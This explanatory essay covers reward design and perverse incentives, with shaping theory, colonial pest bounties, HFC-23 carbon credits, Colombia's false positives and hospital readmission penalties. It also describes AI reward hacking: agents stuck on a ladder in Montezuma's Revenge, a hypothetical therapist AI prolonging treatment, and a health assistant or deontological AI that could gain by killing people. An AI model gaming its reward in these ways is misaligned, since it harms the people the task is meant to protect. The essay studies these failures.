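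| Pushes the child in and leaves it there | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | −1 |

Pushing the child in and then rescuing it now earns the robot a net reward of zero, so the robot has no incentive to do this or to avoid it.

The problem gets worse over a longer period. A robot that keeps the child safe goes on losing 0.1 a step, and these losses, once discounted, add up to −1, the same total as for pushing the child in and leaving it there. So the robot is indifferent even to whether it ever pulls the child out. It had no preference between these outcomes before the extra rewards and penalties were added, and the theorem guarantees that adding them leaves its preferences unchanged.

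The designer therefore has to include a penalty for endangering someone in R, the underlying reward. Suppose R subtracts 0.5 for each step the child spends in the water. Pushing the child in and then rescuing them includes one such step, which lowers the total by 0.45 after discounting, to −0.64, compared with −0.19 for keeping the child safe. This gap of 0.45 comes entirely from R, so it would be the same with any potential or with none. Leaving the child in the water forever would reduce the total by 4.5 under R, so the robot now also has a reason to rescue the child.

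This version of R subtracts the same amount whether a child slips in or the robot pushes the child in. That may be acceptable for a nanny, whose job includes preventing slips. A designer who thinks the push is worse has to add a penalty for the act itself, then decide which harms to blame on the agent and how large the penalty should be.

In the lifeguard example, a charge for creating danger that only equals the reward for rescue is a weak deterrent. If r and d are both 1, a push followed by a rescue is worth −q − k. If a rescue has a 1% chance of failing and k is close to zero for the program, it loses about 0.01 points per push, and any larger side benefit makes pushing worthwhile. For example, if the designer also awards 0.05 points for each use of the rescue equipment, to make sure the equipment works, the program again has a reason to push people in.

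Leaving γ out of the formula happens to help here. A designer who simply pays 1 when a person reaches safety and charges 1 when a person leaves it is using Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The first part can't change the agent's preferences. The second part is a small bonus of 0.1 for each step that ends in a safe state. The robot now gets 0 for staying safe for two steps and −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 for pushing and rescuing, so it prefers not to push if it discounts the future. The bonus is harmless when the high-potential state is what the designer wants. If that state is only a stage on the way, as in the middle of Klassen's track, the bonus gives the agent a reason to stop there.

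### Closing time and missing records

The sum has no leftover term only if the task goes on indefinitely or the designer handles its end correctly. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what goes wrong when training runs in separate episodes, as it often does. In its example, an agent chooses between a final state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with the extra rewards it compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. This happens because the leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), depends on the state in which the episode ends, and therefore on the agent's actions.

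A designer of a prevented-harm score could easily make this mistake by scoring a rescue above ordinary safety. Suppose the town gives a potential of 2 to a rescued swimmer, 1 to a swimmer who was never in trouble and 0 to one in the water, again with γ at 0.9. A lifeguard who uses the last two steps before closing time to push someone in and rescue him gets −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.62. If she had left him alone, she would have got −0.19. Over an unlimited future this potential would be harmless, because later charges for remaining in a high-potential state would cancel the gain, but closing time ends the scoring before those charges apply.

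Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode ends. The agent then loses the potential it has built up on the last move, and both of the lifeguard's options total −1. The rule also covers episodes that end after a fixed number of steps, where any state can be the last.

The cancellation also depends on recording charges as reliably as credits. A lifeguard who pushes someone in and then rescues them will report only the rescue. If the town detects a push with probability m, pushing and rescuing is worth (1 − q)r − md − k. With r and d at 1, q at 0.01 and k at zero, that is 0.99 − m, so pushing is profitable if the town misses more than 1% of pushes.

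Keeping a single record of each swimmer's condition is safer than keeping separate counts of rescues and pushes. Nobody can rescue a swimmer who was not in trouble, so each rescue is evidence that the swimmer left safety at some point. The town can therefore enter the charge before it pays the credit, without having to catch anyone pushing. However, an honest lifeguard also earns nothing extra for rescuing a swimmer who was safe when the shift began. Apart from discounting, the charge for the accident cancels her credit for the rescue, so the town has to pay her for her work in some other way.

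### Paying for a stage on the way

A reward for progress can also lead an agent to stop halfway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function mixes up an instrumental goal, which people want for what it leads to, and a terminal goal, which they want for itself. They distinguish a state's reward, r, from its value, V, which also counts the rewards that will follow if the agent acts optimally. A visit to the dentist has a low reward and a high value. A proxy conflates the two if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

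(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 and usually has to wait a long time before it can move on. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step and can move to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward M. After that it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01 per step. An agent that always moves on when it can averages about 0.97 points per step.

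Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 5 points instead of −1. Under the proxy, an agent that keeps moving averages 1.03 points per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal averages 5. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, if M is large enough and leaving the common state is unlikely enough.

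Such proxies can arise when a program learns its reward function from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and care about staying healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single moves by the value of where each move leads, but the program treats their choices as based on immediate reward, with unlimited data the program learns V itself, up to a constant. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and others trained agents to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agents stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely because the learned reward function gave them points there.

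This theorem doesn't explain why pay per rescue leads a lifeguard to push people in, even though a rescue is a means and safety is the end. If the true reward is a point for each step that a swimmer is safe, safety has both a higher reward and a higher value than being in the water. Any mixture of reward and value therefore ranks safety higher too, and an agent that maximises the mixture keeps people out of the water. The lifeguard gains by pushing people in because the town rewards an event, the move from the water to safety, which no mixture of state values rewards.

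The result applies better to a rescue already under way, but only if the score stops counting people once they are safe. Imagine a rescue program that gets 100 points for bringing a swimmer ashore, a few points for each step it spends holding one in the water, and nothing for people already ashore. If swimmers seldom get into trouble, the program can earn more by holding one offshore than by bringing him in and waiting for the next. Marklund and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The treatment begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then gradually asks for longer. If the therapist's reward function gives points for the short successes, and a cured patient leaves, the therapist may keep repeating the short exercises and never finish the cure.

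The paper limits the theorem to its three-state example and describes its definition of conflation as probably too strict for real settings. It predicts trouble in other settings where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in low-reward, high-value states. A designer can check a score for both conditions without relying on the theorem.

V is also the potential function that Klassen recommends approximating, because setting Φ equal to V makes the task easy to learn. Rewarding the program for changes in V does no harm, but giving it V as a reward at every step can do a lot of harm. Suppose the town assigns a potential of 0 to a struggling swimmer, 0.5 to one the program is holding and 1 to one on the sand, with γ at 0.9. The program earns 0.45 for reaching the swimmer, loses 0.05 for each step it waits with him offshore, and earns 0.4 for bringing him ashore.

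## Paying for each threat removed: bounties, gas credits and body counts

Creating a danger and then removing it is worth (1 − q)r − d − k, where d is the charge for creating the danger and k is the cost and risk of producing it. Schemes that pay for each threat removed seldom charge anyone for creating one, so d is usually zero and only k discourages people from producing threats to collect the bounty. Some people can collect it with fake threats, because the payer can't tell them from real ones.

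### The Delhi cobras

In the usual story, British officials in Delhi paid for every dead cobra, and people began breeding cobras for the money. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and finds little historical evidence for it.

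The most detailed check on whether people bred snakes for bounties is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Indian snake-rescue group Friends of Snakes Society. The group searched newspapers and government records from 1868 to 1894 and found that bounties were paid but did not find any breeders. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, in southern India, began paying two annas (threepence) for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The year's total passed 1.25 million and cost the government £15,728. In May 1873 the government limited the reward to cobras and halved it. That September, a newspaper reported that people had allegedly bred cobras for the reward, but it doubted this because the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

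Officials took up the suspicion anyway. In 1877 the Bombay government refused to raise its rewards for snakes, saying this would "put a premium on breeding them", but it cited no case of anyone doing so. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about captive breeding. The society's secretary called it "highly improbable" and had never heard of cobras breeding in confinement. He thought the rumour came from people who picked up wild snakes' eggs, kept them until they hatched and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a leading authority on snakebite, wrote that breeding would never pay because snakes take so long to grow.

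Fayrer's argument is weaker than it looks. If officials paid for hatchlings, a breeder wouldn't have had to wait for the snakes to grow. Collecting wild eggs also inflates the count without any breeding, because many of the hatchlings would probably have died young anyway.

Historians can confirm the bounties and the officials' suspicions, but the Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, and none of the rumours it traced concerns Delhi. The society campaigns for snakes and wants economists to drop the term, and the lack of records doesn't rule out a few breeders. Even so, Hanoi is a better example for anyone who wants a documented case of people breeding pests for a bounty.

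### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared that rats arriving by ship and train from southern China would bring bubonic plague. Rats were already thriving in the city's new sewers, and the sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt them. In April, the city offered the public about a cent for each dead rat. Officials didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked only for the tails.

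The historian Michael Vann came across Hanoi's rat bounty in a French colonial archive, in a file of about a hundred forms recording how many rats were killed each day. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the totals began at a few hundred a day, often reached 7,000 to 14,000, and once passed 20,000. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails and found that people were cutting off the tails for the bounty and releasing the rats to breed. People were also farming rats in villages outside the city and smuggling them in from all over northern Vietnam. The last form in the file, from July, records no rats killed.

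Paying for whole rats instead of tails would have stopped people from cutting off tails and releasing the rats, but not from farming or smuggling them. A clerk can't tell a farmed rat's carcass from a sewer rat's, and smuggled rats posed no danger to Hanoi until people brought them there to collect the bounty.

The forms are good evidence of how many tails the city counted, but they don't explain the numbers. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann says he spent about six years reconstructing the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. In his accounts, he doesn't estimate how many tails came from farmed rats or whether the city ended up with more or fewer rats. The authorities eventually concluded that quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and seizing corpses worked better against plague, although these measures angered the population.

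### Why burning a waste gas paid so well

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Polluters in rich countries bought these credits to cover their own emissions. The most profitable projects burned HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning a tonne earned 11,700 credits.

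*Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects* (Schneider, Graichen and Stricker, 2004) warned early that awarding carbon credits for burning HFC-23 would go wrong. Burning the gas cost between $0.30 and $0.80 per credit, while credits sold for roughly $3 to $10. The price depended on what buyers would otherwise pay to cut carbon dioxide, not on the cost of burning HFC-23.

Under the scheme's default assumption, a factory produced 40 grams of HFC-23 with each kilogram of refrigerant, enough for 0.468 credits. If credits sold for $10 and burning the gas cost $0.30 per credit, the factory gained 0.468 × $9.70 = $4.54 on a kilogram of refrigerant that cost about $1.70 to make, so it could throw the refrigerant away and still make money. Schneider and colleagues calculated that this became possible at a credit price of about $4. Credit prices later peaked above €24 in 2008, according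 to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

If a factory makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and burns it, the damage comes from the credits rather than the gas, because the credits allow their buyers to emit 11,700 more tonnes of carbon dioxide. Any extra refrigerant that leaks also harms the ozone layer and warms the climate.

### How the factories followed the rules

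The regulators foresaw the problem and set two limits, which the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”* describes. A factory could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level between 2000 and 2004. It could claim waste gas only up to its lowest annual waste rate from the same period or 3%, whichever was lower. The rules also excluded new factories.

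A hypothetical factory with ceilings of 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant and a 3% waste rate burns 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and earns 3.51 million credits if it runs at both limits. If its engineers halve the waste rate, it loses half of those credits, or about $17.6 million at $10 each. The factory can't profit by exceeding the ceilings, but it has a reason not to fall below them.

Real factories behaved much like this. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) analysed 163 monitoring reports from the projects. Eleven of the 17 projects that had received credits kept their waste rates at or just above the ceiling, although most factories' rates had varied much more before the scheme. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut back or shut down. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next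 crediting year. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted twelve factories that stopped production when they reached the limit.

The most telling evidence comes from two factories that used up their allowance early and then ran for a whole reporting period in which they could earn nothing from waste gas. Waste rates at both fell well below the ceiling. One, in Changshu, China, averaged 1.1% over five months while making refrigerant at its normal pace. Its lowest yearly rate before the scheme had been 1.64%. Two factories are a small sample, but it is hard to explain why both became more efficient just when waste gas stopped earning them money, unless they had been producing extra gas to get paid for it.

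*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) took the case into the academic literature and proposed a much stricter benchmark for the waste gas. The legal scholar Michael Wara had criticised the scheme earlier, mainly for its cost. He told Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) that it was sending the developed world's money for such projects to one industry. Wara later presented evidence that factories had also raised their emissions during the years used to set their ceilings.

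The World Bank defended the projects. According to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*, it said that factories outside the scheme were less efficient and that credits brought in less than refrigerant sales did. The UN panel disagreed on the second point, writing in its note that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. But it also pointed out that factories in the scheme may have taken business from others, in which case some of their extra output would not have added to world production.

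Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, estimated the net effect of 12 projects in China and Mexico. Some credits matched no real reduction, but the ceilings stayed fixed as the industry grew, so factories also burned gas that earned them nothing. The two amounts nearly cancelled out. This is consistent with the evidence of gaming, since a factory can produce extra waste gas to earn credits even if it would have emitted more in total without the scheme. The estimate depends on projections of how fast emissions would have grown, which nobody could observe.

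### Why the regulator kept paying

Better information about the factories might not have been enough. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Calel (2011) responds to Schneider with a game in which the regulator knows exactly what would happen without credits and still issues them.

Suppose a developer can build a factory that emits 100 units a year, or 10 with an incinerator, and that the alternative project would emit 2. The developer will build the factory only if it expects credits, and it won't pay for an incinerator without them. The regulator would prefer no factory and may announce that it will refuse credits. But once the factory exists, granting credits cuts emissions from 100 units to 10, so the regulator grants them. The developer expects this and builds. Calel finds that repeating the interaction doesn't help, because a developer who always builds gets the best result every time.

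Calel's regulator counts only the factory's emissions. If the credits let their buyers emit another 90 units, total emissions are 100 units whether or not the regulator pays, so it has no reason to give in. The argument is therefore stronger when the reward is cash. For example, a town that has promised never to pay for staged rescues would still rather pay a lifeguard than let a swimmer drown.

Calel proposes either a regulator that can commit to refusing or a public fund that pays for the incinerators directly. The rule excluding new factories was already such a commitment, and regulators kept to it. Munnings and colleagues reject the popular belief that the credits led companies to build new refrigerant factories, because new factories couldn't take part.

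### Changing the rate

Carbon Market Watch proposed crediting every factory as if its waste rate were 0.2%, far below what any of them achieved. A factory would lose nothing by running more efficiently. A low rate also gives factories less reason to make refrigerant nobody wants. The following figures are for a factory with a true waste rate of 3%, a price of $10 a credit, and a cost of $0.30 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent to burn all its gas.

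| Waste rate that earns credits | Gain per kilogram of refrigerant | Share of the $1.70 production cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.40 | 200% |
| 1% | $1.06 | 63% |
| 0.2% | $0.13 | 8% |

The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), and later settled on a default rate of 1%. This removed the reward for wasting gas but left a large subsidy for making refrigerant. At the 2008 peak price, the subsidy would have exceeded the production cost. In a press release on PR Newswire, the scheme's critics objected to the remaining subsidy and to the new rate not applying to crediting periods already under way. The European Union had already decided to bar companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand imposed a similar ban from December 2012.

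A ban stops the gaming but also removes the reason to burn the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories would emit the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme. They put the cost of an incinerator at about $13.6 million, so equipping all 19 projects would have cost roughly $260 million. At $10 each, the 540 million credits the projects received would have cost $5.4 billion. Funding the incinerators directly looks much cheaper than buying credits, and it gives nobody a reason to make more gas.

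### What Russian factories did without the ceilings

Joint Implementation, a sister scheme to the CDM, covered projects in countries that had their own emission targets, including Russia. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian factories that earned credits for burning HFC-23 and SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011 three projects removed the safeguards from their project documents and then produced more waste gas than ever before, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that waste gas rose at at least two factories without a matching rise in their main product, so growing demand is an unlikely explanation.

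The contrast suggests that the CDM's ceilings did more good than their critics thought. Factories with ceilings ran up to the limit and stopped, whereas the Russian factories raised their waste to record levels after losing their safeguards. The comparison isn't controlled, because the countries and factories differed. Much of the evidence on both schemes comes from one researcher, Lambert Schneider, although the UN panel found similar production patterns in the CDM factories' monitoring reports.

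### Colombia's "false positives"

After Álvaro Uribe became Colombia's president in 2002, his government pressed the army for faster results against guerrillas. Commanders judged units largely by how many guerrillas they killed. Soldiers could earn leave, medals and promotion for kills, and a 2005 defence ministry directive set cash rewards for the capture or death of members of armed groups.

Some soldiers responded by murdering civilians, placing weapons beside the bodies and reporting the dead as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". The scandal broke in 2008 over young men from Soacha, a poor town next to Bogotá. Recruiters had promised them work, and the army then reported that they had died in combat hundreds of kilometres away.

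The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court created under the 2016 peace agreement, announced in February 2021 that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people in this way between 2002 and 2008. The court compared records from prosecutors, other state bodies and human rights groups. Its figure is a minimum because a murder that everyone accepted as a combat death would not appear in any of these records.

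*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the incentives were responsible by comparing how killings changed after 2002 across Colombia's municipalities. Colonels and generals both commanded brigades, but colonels had more to gain from promotion. The paper found that murders rose most where colonels were in charge and where weak local courts made punishment unlikely, as expected if the pressure for kills led to murders. Courts also deteriorated in municipalities with more colonels, with no discernible improvement in security.

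This design rules out explanations that apply equally to the whole country, such as a general escalation of the war, but the army may have sent colonels to places where murders would have risen anyway. The comparison starts in 2002, three years before the directive on rewards, so it measures career incentives more than cash. The result for courts is probably an underestimate if places with weak courts also recorded a smaller share of their murders.

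In the formula, weak courts lower k, the killer's expected penalty. The reward r stays the same, and the army does not penalize the killing of a civilian unless somebody exposes the murder.

In 2007 the defence ministry told the army to value demobilisations above captures, and captures above kills. This ranking makes fraud harder, because a captured man can tell a judge who he is. In 2008 the government dismissed 27 members of the army, including three generals. Reported cases then fell sharply. These changes came close together and during a public scandal, so we can't tell which of them worked.

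### Production and verification

These cases call for different repairs, depending on whether people made real threats or passed off something else as one.

| Case | How hard it was to make a threat | How easily a false claim could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Snakes in Madras | Hard, as naturalists knew of no cobras bred in captivity | Fairly hard, though hatchlings may have counted in full |
| Rats in Hanoi | Easy | Easy, as a tail didn't prove a death |
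| HFC-23 | Very easy, by running a factory less efficiently | Hard, as factories had to report what they produced |
| Colombia | Not needed | Easy, as the victims were dead and local courts were often weak |

With HFC-23, it helped to limit how much gas could earn credits, and then to set a rate so low that wasting gas gained nothing. Better measurement would have done little, because the gas was real and the factories did burn it. In Colombia, the central failure was that soldiers decided who counted as a guerrilla and few outsiders checked, though a lower reward per kill would have reduced the temptation. Hanoi needed both a stricter test for dead rats and a smaller or capped reward, because the test alone would not have stopped people from farming rats.

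An auditor can ask how much it would cost the agent to produce one more of whatever the score counts, and who other than the agent checks that each one is genuine. If producing one costs less than the reward, inspecting what is handed in will not fix the scheme, however thorough the inspection.

### When a bounty is a good idea

Bounties get people to act quickly. Even Schneider and colleagues, who preferred public funding for HFC-23, conceded that it might be slower because factories would have less reason to take part. Every eligible factory joined the credit scheme, although China taxed the proceeds at 65%. In Madras, the count rose from 74 snakes a month to more than 400,000 in a year, at threepence each. A bounty also requires no forecast of what would otherwise have happened, and it rewards people for using local knowledge that officials lack, such as where the snakes are.

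The case for paying per threat removed is strongest when nobody can make more of the threat. Suppose a government pays people for each unexploded bomb they report from a war that ended 80 years ago. The supply is fixed, and an expert can check a bomb's age from its markings. People might still smuggle bombs in from a neighboring province that paid nothing, as they did with rats in Hanoi, but they would have no reason to if the government paid only for reports of bombs left where they lie.

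Paying to destroy an industrial gas can also work. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) questioned about three-quarters of the credits from Joint Implementation, but the projects they rated highly removed nitrous oxide, a waste gas from nitric acid factories.

Even an honest count of threats removed doesn't show that people are safer. In 1876 people in two districts of the Bombay Presidency killed more than 150,000 snakes, yet the government found that snakebite killed far more people than other animals. At Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, the number of feral pigs rose during a 2007–2008 bounty on their tails. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors, but a study attributed most of the increase to the hunt itself. The hunters' bait fed the pigs, and hunters preferred large males to the females that produced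 the next litters. A payer therefore needs to count snakebites or surviving pigs as well as the bodies people hand in.

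## Counting people kept safe, so that removing the victim does not pay

A government that counts snakebites instead of dead snakes is measuring the harm it cares about, but its count will also fall if there are fewer people to bite.

For a given baseline B, the score S = B − cnp is highest when n, the number of people in danger, is 0, as on the emptied beach. The same is true of any score that only subtracts. If hᵢ is the harm to person i, and no hᵢ can be negative, then

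S = −(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

can never rise above 0, and it is exactly 0 when nobody is left. A population that suffered no harm at all would also score 0. But living people always run some risk, so the agent can expect less than 0 for as long as anyone is alive. Unless the score charges enough for the removal itself, removing people is the surest way to raise it.

### One hundred patients

A hypothetical clinic looks after 100 patients for a year. If it does nothing extra, ten of them fall ill, each loses half a year of health, and all ten recover. The clinic can identify five of the ten in advance. In the table, a year in good health counts as 1 and a year with the illness as 0.5.

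| What the clinic does | Illnesses | Illness rate on its list | Patients alive | Healthy life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 10 | 10% | 100 | 95 |
| Prevents the illness in those five | 5 | 5% | 100 | 97.5 |
| Kills the five on 1 January | 5 | 5.3% | 95 | 92.5 |
| Strikes the five off its list | 5 | 5.3% | 100 | 95 |

Suppose 10 of a clinic's 100 patients would fall ill. Counting illnesses gives the clinic the same credit for curing five of them, killing them or striking them off its list. Dividing by the number of patients barely changes this. It does remove the credit for killing five patients at random, because about 9.5 of the remaining 95 would still fall ill and the rate would stay at 10%. So a rate gives some protection to the average patient but almost none to those at highest risk.

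The number of patients alive falls when the clinic kills patients, but it is the same whether the clinic practises prevention or does nothing. Counting healthy life-years puts the first three rows in the right order. The last row is right only if somebody keeps following the five patients after they leave the list. Otherwise the clinic's records show 95 patients and 92.5 healthy years.

The objective has to use total life-years, because the average per living patient rises from 0.95 to 0.974 when the clinic kills the five, almost as high as when it treats them. A total can also fail if it gives some illnesses a value below zero. Some scales in health economics give the worst states negative values to mark them as worse than death, and a program that maximised such a total would gain by killing anyone it expected to remain in one of those states.

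### The same argument about AI systems

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates this point with a thought experiment about an AI given the goal "reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases". The goal sounds harmless, but the AI might decide that the best way to meet it is to eliminate all life.

A smaller example comes from a forum exchange about impact penalties, which discourage an AI from having large effects on the world. The penalty under discussion applied to gains in power. One participant imagined an assistant meant to keep its user healthy, whose objective is highest when the user is dead, because the dead can't get sick. Killing the user wouldn't trigger the penalty, because the assistant would gain no power and would probably lose some when other people switched it off. The other participant replied that the penalty was meant to stop catastrophes on the scale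 of humanity, and conceded that the agent might still do bad things.

The threat of being switched off doesn't deter this assistant either. If its score only subtracts days of illness, the score stops falling once the user is dead, whether or not the assistant is still running. An assistant that earned a point for each day its user was alive and well would earn no more points after the user died.

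### The world-exploder

Moral philosophers have argued about the same feature since the 1950s. Negative utilitarianism, in its strong form, holds that an act is right if it leaves no more suffering than any other available act would, and happiness doesn't count. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that, under this view, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. Philosophers call such a ruler a benevolent world-exploder. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who made it in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory.

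One reply is that killing everyone would seldom reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which suffer. If all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again. An AI able to wipe out humanity might also create far more beings elsewhere. These considerations may help negative utilitarianism, but they don't help the clinic, because its program counts only illnesses among its own patients and loses no points for suffering animals or for life that evolves later.

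Other philosophers answer that a sensible utilitarian would develop a settled refusal to kill, because people with that disposition usually do more good. Knutsson doesn't accept this, since utilitarianism would still make killing right in some cases, and it might be best for a few powerful people to lack the disposition.

Knutsson's main reply is that rival theories have the same problem. Traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, implies that someone should kill everybody, even people whose lives are good, if their replacements would have slightly more well-being in total. Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984, and Knutsson finds it at least as damaging as the world-exploder argument. He thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to make room for happier beings.

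Replacement is the more useful half of this debate for someone writing a score, because adding up healthy life-years seems a natural repair. Such a total protects existing people only if newcomers can't make up for their loss. Suppose the clinic kills its five high-risk patients and admits five healthy people on the same day. Its total is 92.5 + 5 = 97.5, the same as if it had treated the five patients. If it admits six, it scores 98.5, which is more than it would have scored by treating them.

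### People who do not exist yet

A score can also treat future people as possible victims, and then preventing their births counts as preventing harm. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that some respectable moral theories could lead an AI to this conclusion. Deontology judges acts more by duties and prohibitions than by their results, so it seems safe to teach a machine. Many moderate versions include a harm-benefit asymmetry, which means that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for giving a benefit of the same size.

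According to this argument, having a child both harms and benefits the child, because it causes someone to exist who will feel pain and pleasure. By the asymmetry, a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms. The benefits of an ordinary life are not that much greater, so on this view having children is wrong. For example, if harm weighs ten times as much as benefit, a life with six units of pleasure and one of pain comes out at 6 − 10 = −4, although the person living it may be perfectly content.

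This doesn't yet make the AI dangerous. Most deontologists think that duties govern each agent's own actions, so an AI that thought it wrong to create people presumably wouldn't kill humans to stop them from having children. D'Alessandro worries about what the AI expects to do later. People may plan to use it to settle other planets or create digital minds, and it may regard its help as a terrible wrong that it has to prevent. If it minimises the total wrongs it will ever commit, killing about 10¹⁰ people now could look better than helping to create 10²³. If it won't commit any wrong along the way, it could still try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing.

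The argument works only if the AI accepts the asymmetry in a strong form, applies it to births, and counts its own future acts in this way. Most people who reached such a conclusion would drop one of the premises. D'Alessandro agrees, but says we can't rely on an AI to do the same.

The repairs he considers create new problems. A designer could add an absolute ban on killing, but nearly every act has some chance of causing a death, so a strict ban would forbid nearly everything. Allowing acts below a certain risk solves that, but the rule then gives no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to extinction when both options are over the limit. The designer could also weaken the asymmetry, so that harm weighs only twice as much as benefit. The life in the example would then have a value of 6 − 2 = 4. But the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles simply adding up benefits and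 harms, and the replacement argument applies again.

### Hospital readmissions

The United States has used a score with this flaw in thousands of hospitals. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010. It cuts payments from Medicare, the public insurance for older people, to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The program first covered heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. The penalties started in October 2012 at up to 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments and later rose to 3%. Advisory Board (2025) reported that 240 hospitals, or 8.1%, were expected to lose 1% or more in fiscal year 2026.

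A patient who dies at home a week after discharge can't be readmitted. If 20 of a hospital's 100 patients would have come back but two of them die first, its readmission rate falls from 20% to 18%. *The Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Is Associated With Fewer Readmissions, More Deaths* (Fonarow, Konstam and Yancy, 2017) concludes that the rate measures how much hospital care people use and should not count as a measure of quality. Medicare's separate incentives to reduce deaths were much weaker. NATAP's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018) reprints an estimate that a hospital could have up to 10 to 15 times as much money at stake on readmissions as on deaths.

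Readmissions fell after 2010. Researchers disagree about whether the programme also led to more deaths.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* followed 115,245 heart-failure patients at 416 hospitals. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once the penalties applied. Over the same period, deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* lists another study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi that found higher heart-failure mortality in the penalty phase.

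*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined 8.3 million hospital stays, divided into four periods of two and a half years. For heart failure, the death rate within 30 days of discharge had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. For heart attacks, the rate fell slightly when the programme was announced. The extra deaths after heart failure and pneumonia were mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said that if the programme caused these deaths, it may have led to 10,000 of them in five years.

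*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) used much the same Medicare records and found no evidence of harm. It plotted monthly death rates and looked for a change in trend when the programme was announced or the penalties began. The trend in readmissions turned sharply downwards in 2010. The trend in deaths after discharge showed no significant change for any of the three conditions, and the rise for heart failure had started by 2007. HealthExec's *Readmissions penalties don't increase mortality rates* reports that the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, also found no increase in deaths because of the programme. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues, 2019) found that mortality rose among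 white heart-failure patients but was stable for pneumonia.

### Why the studies disagree

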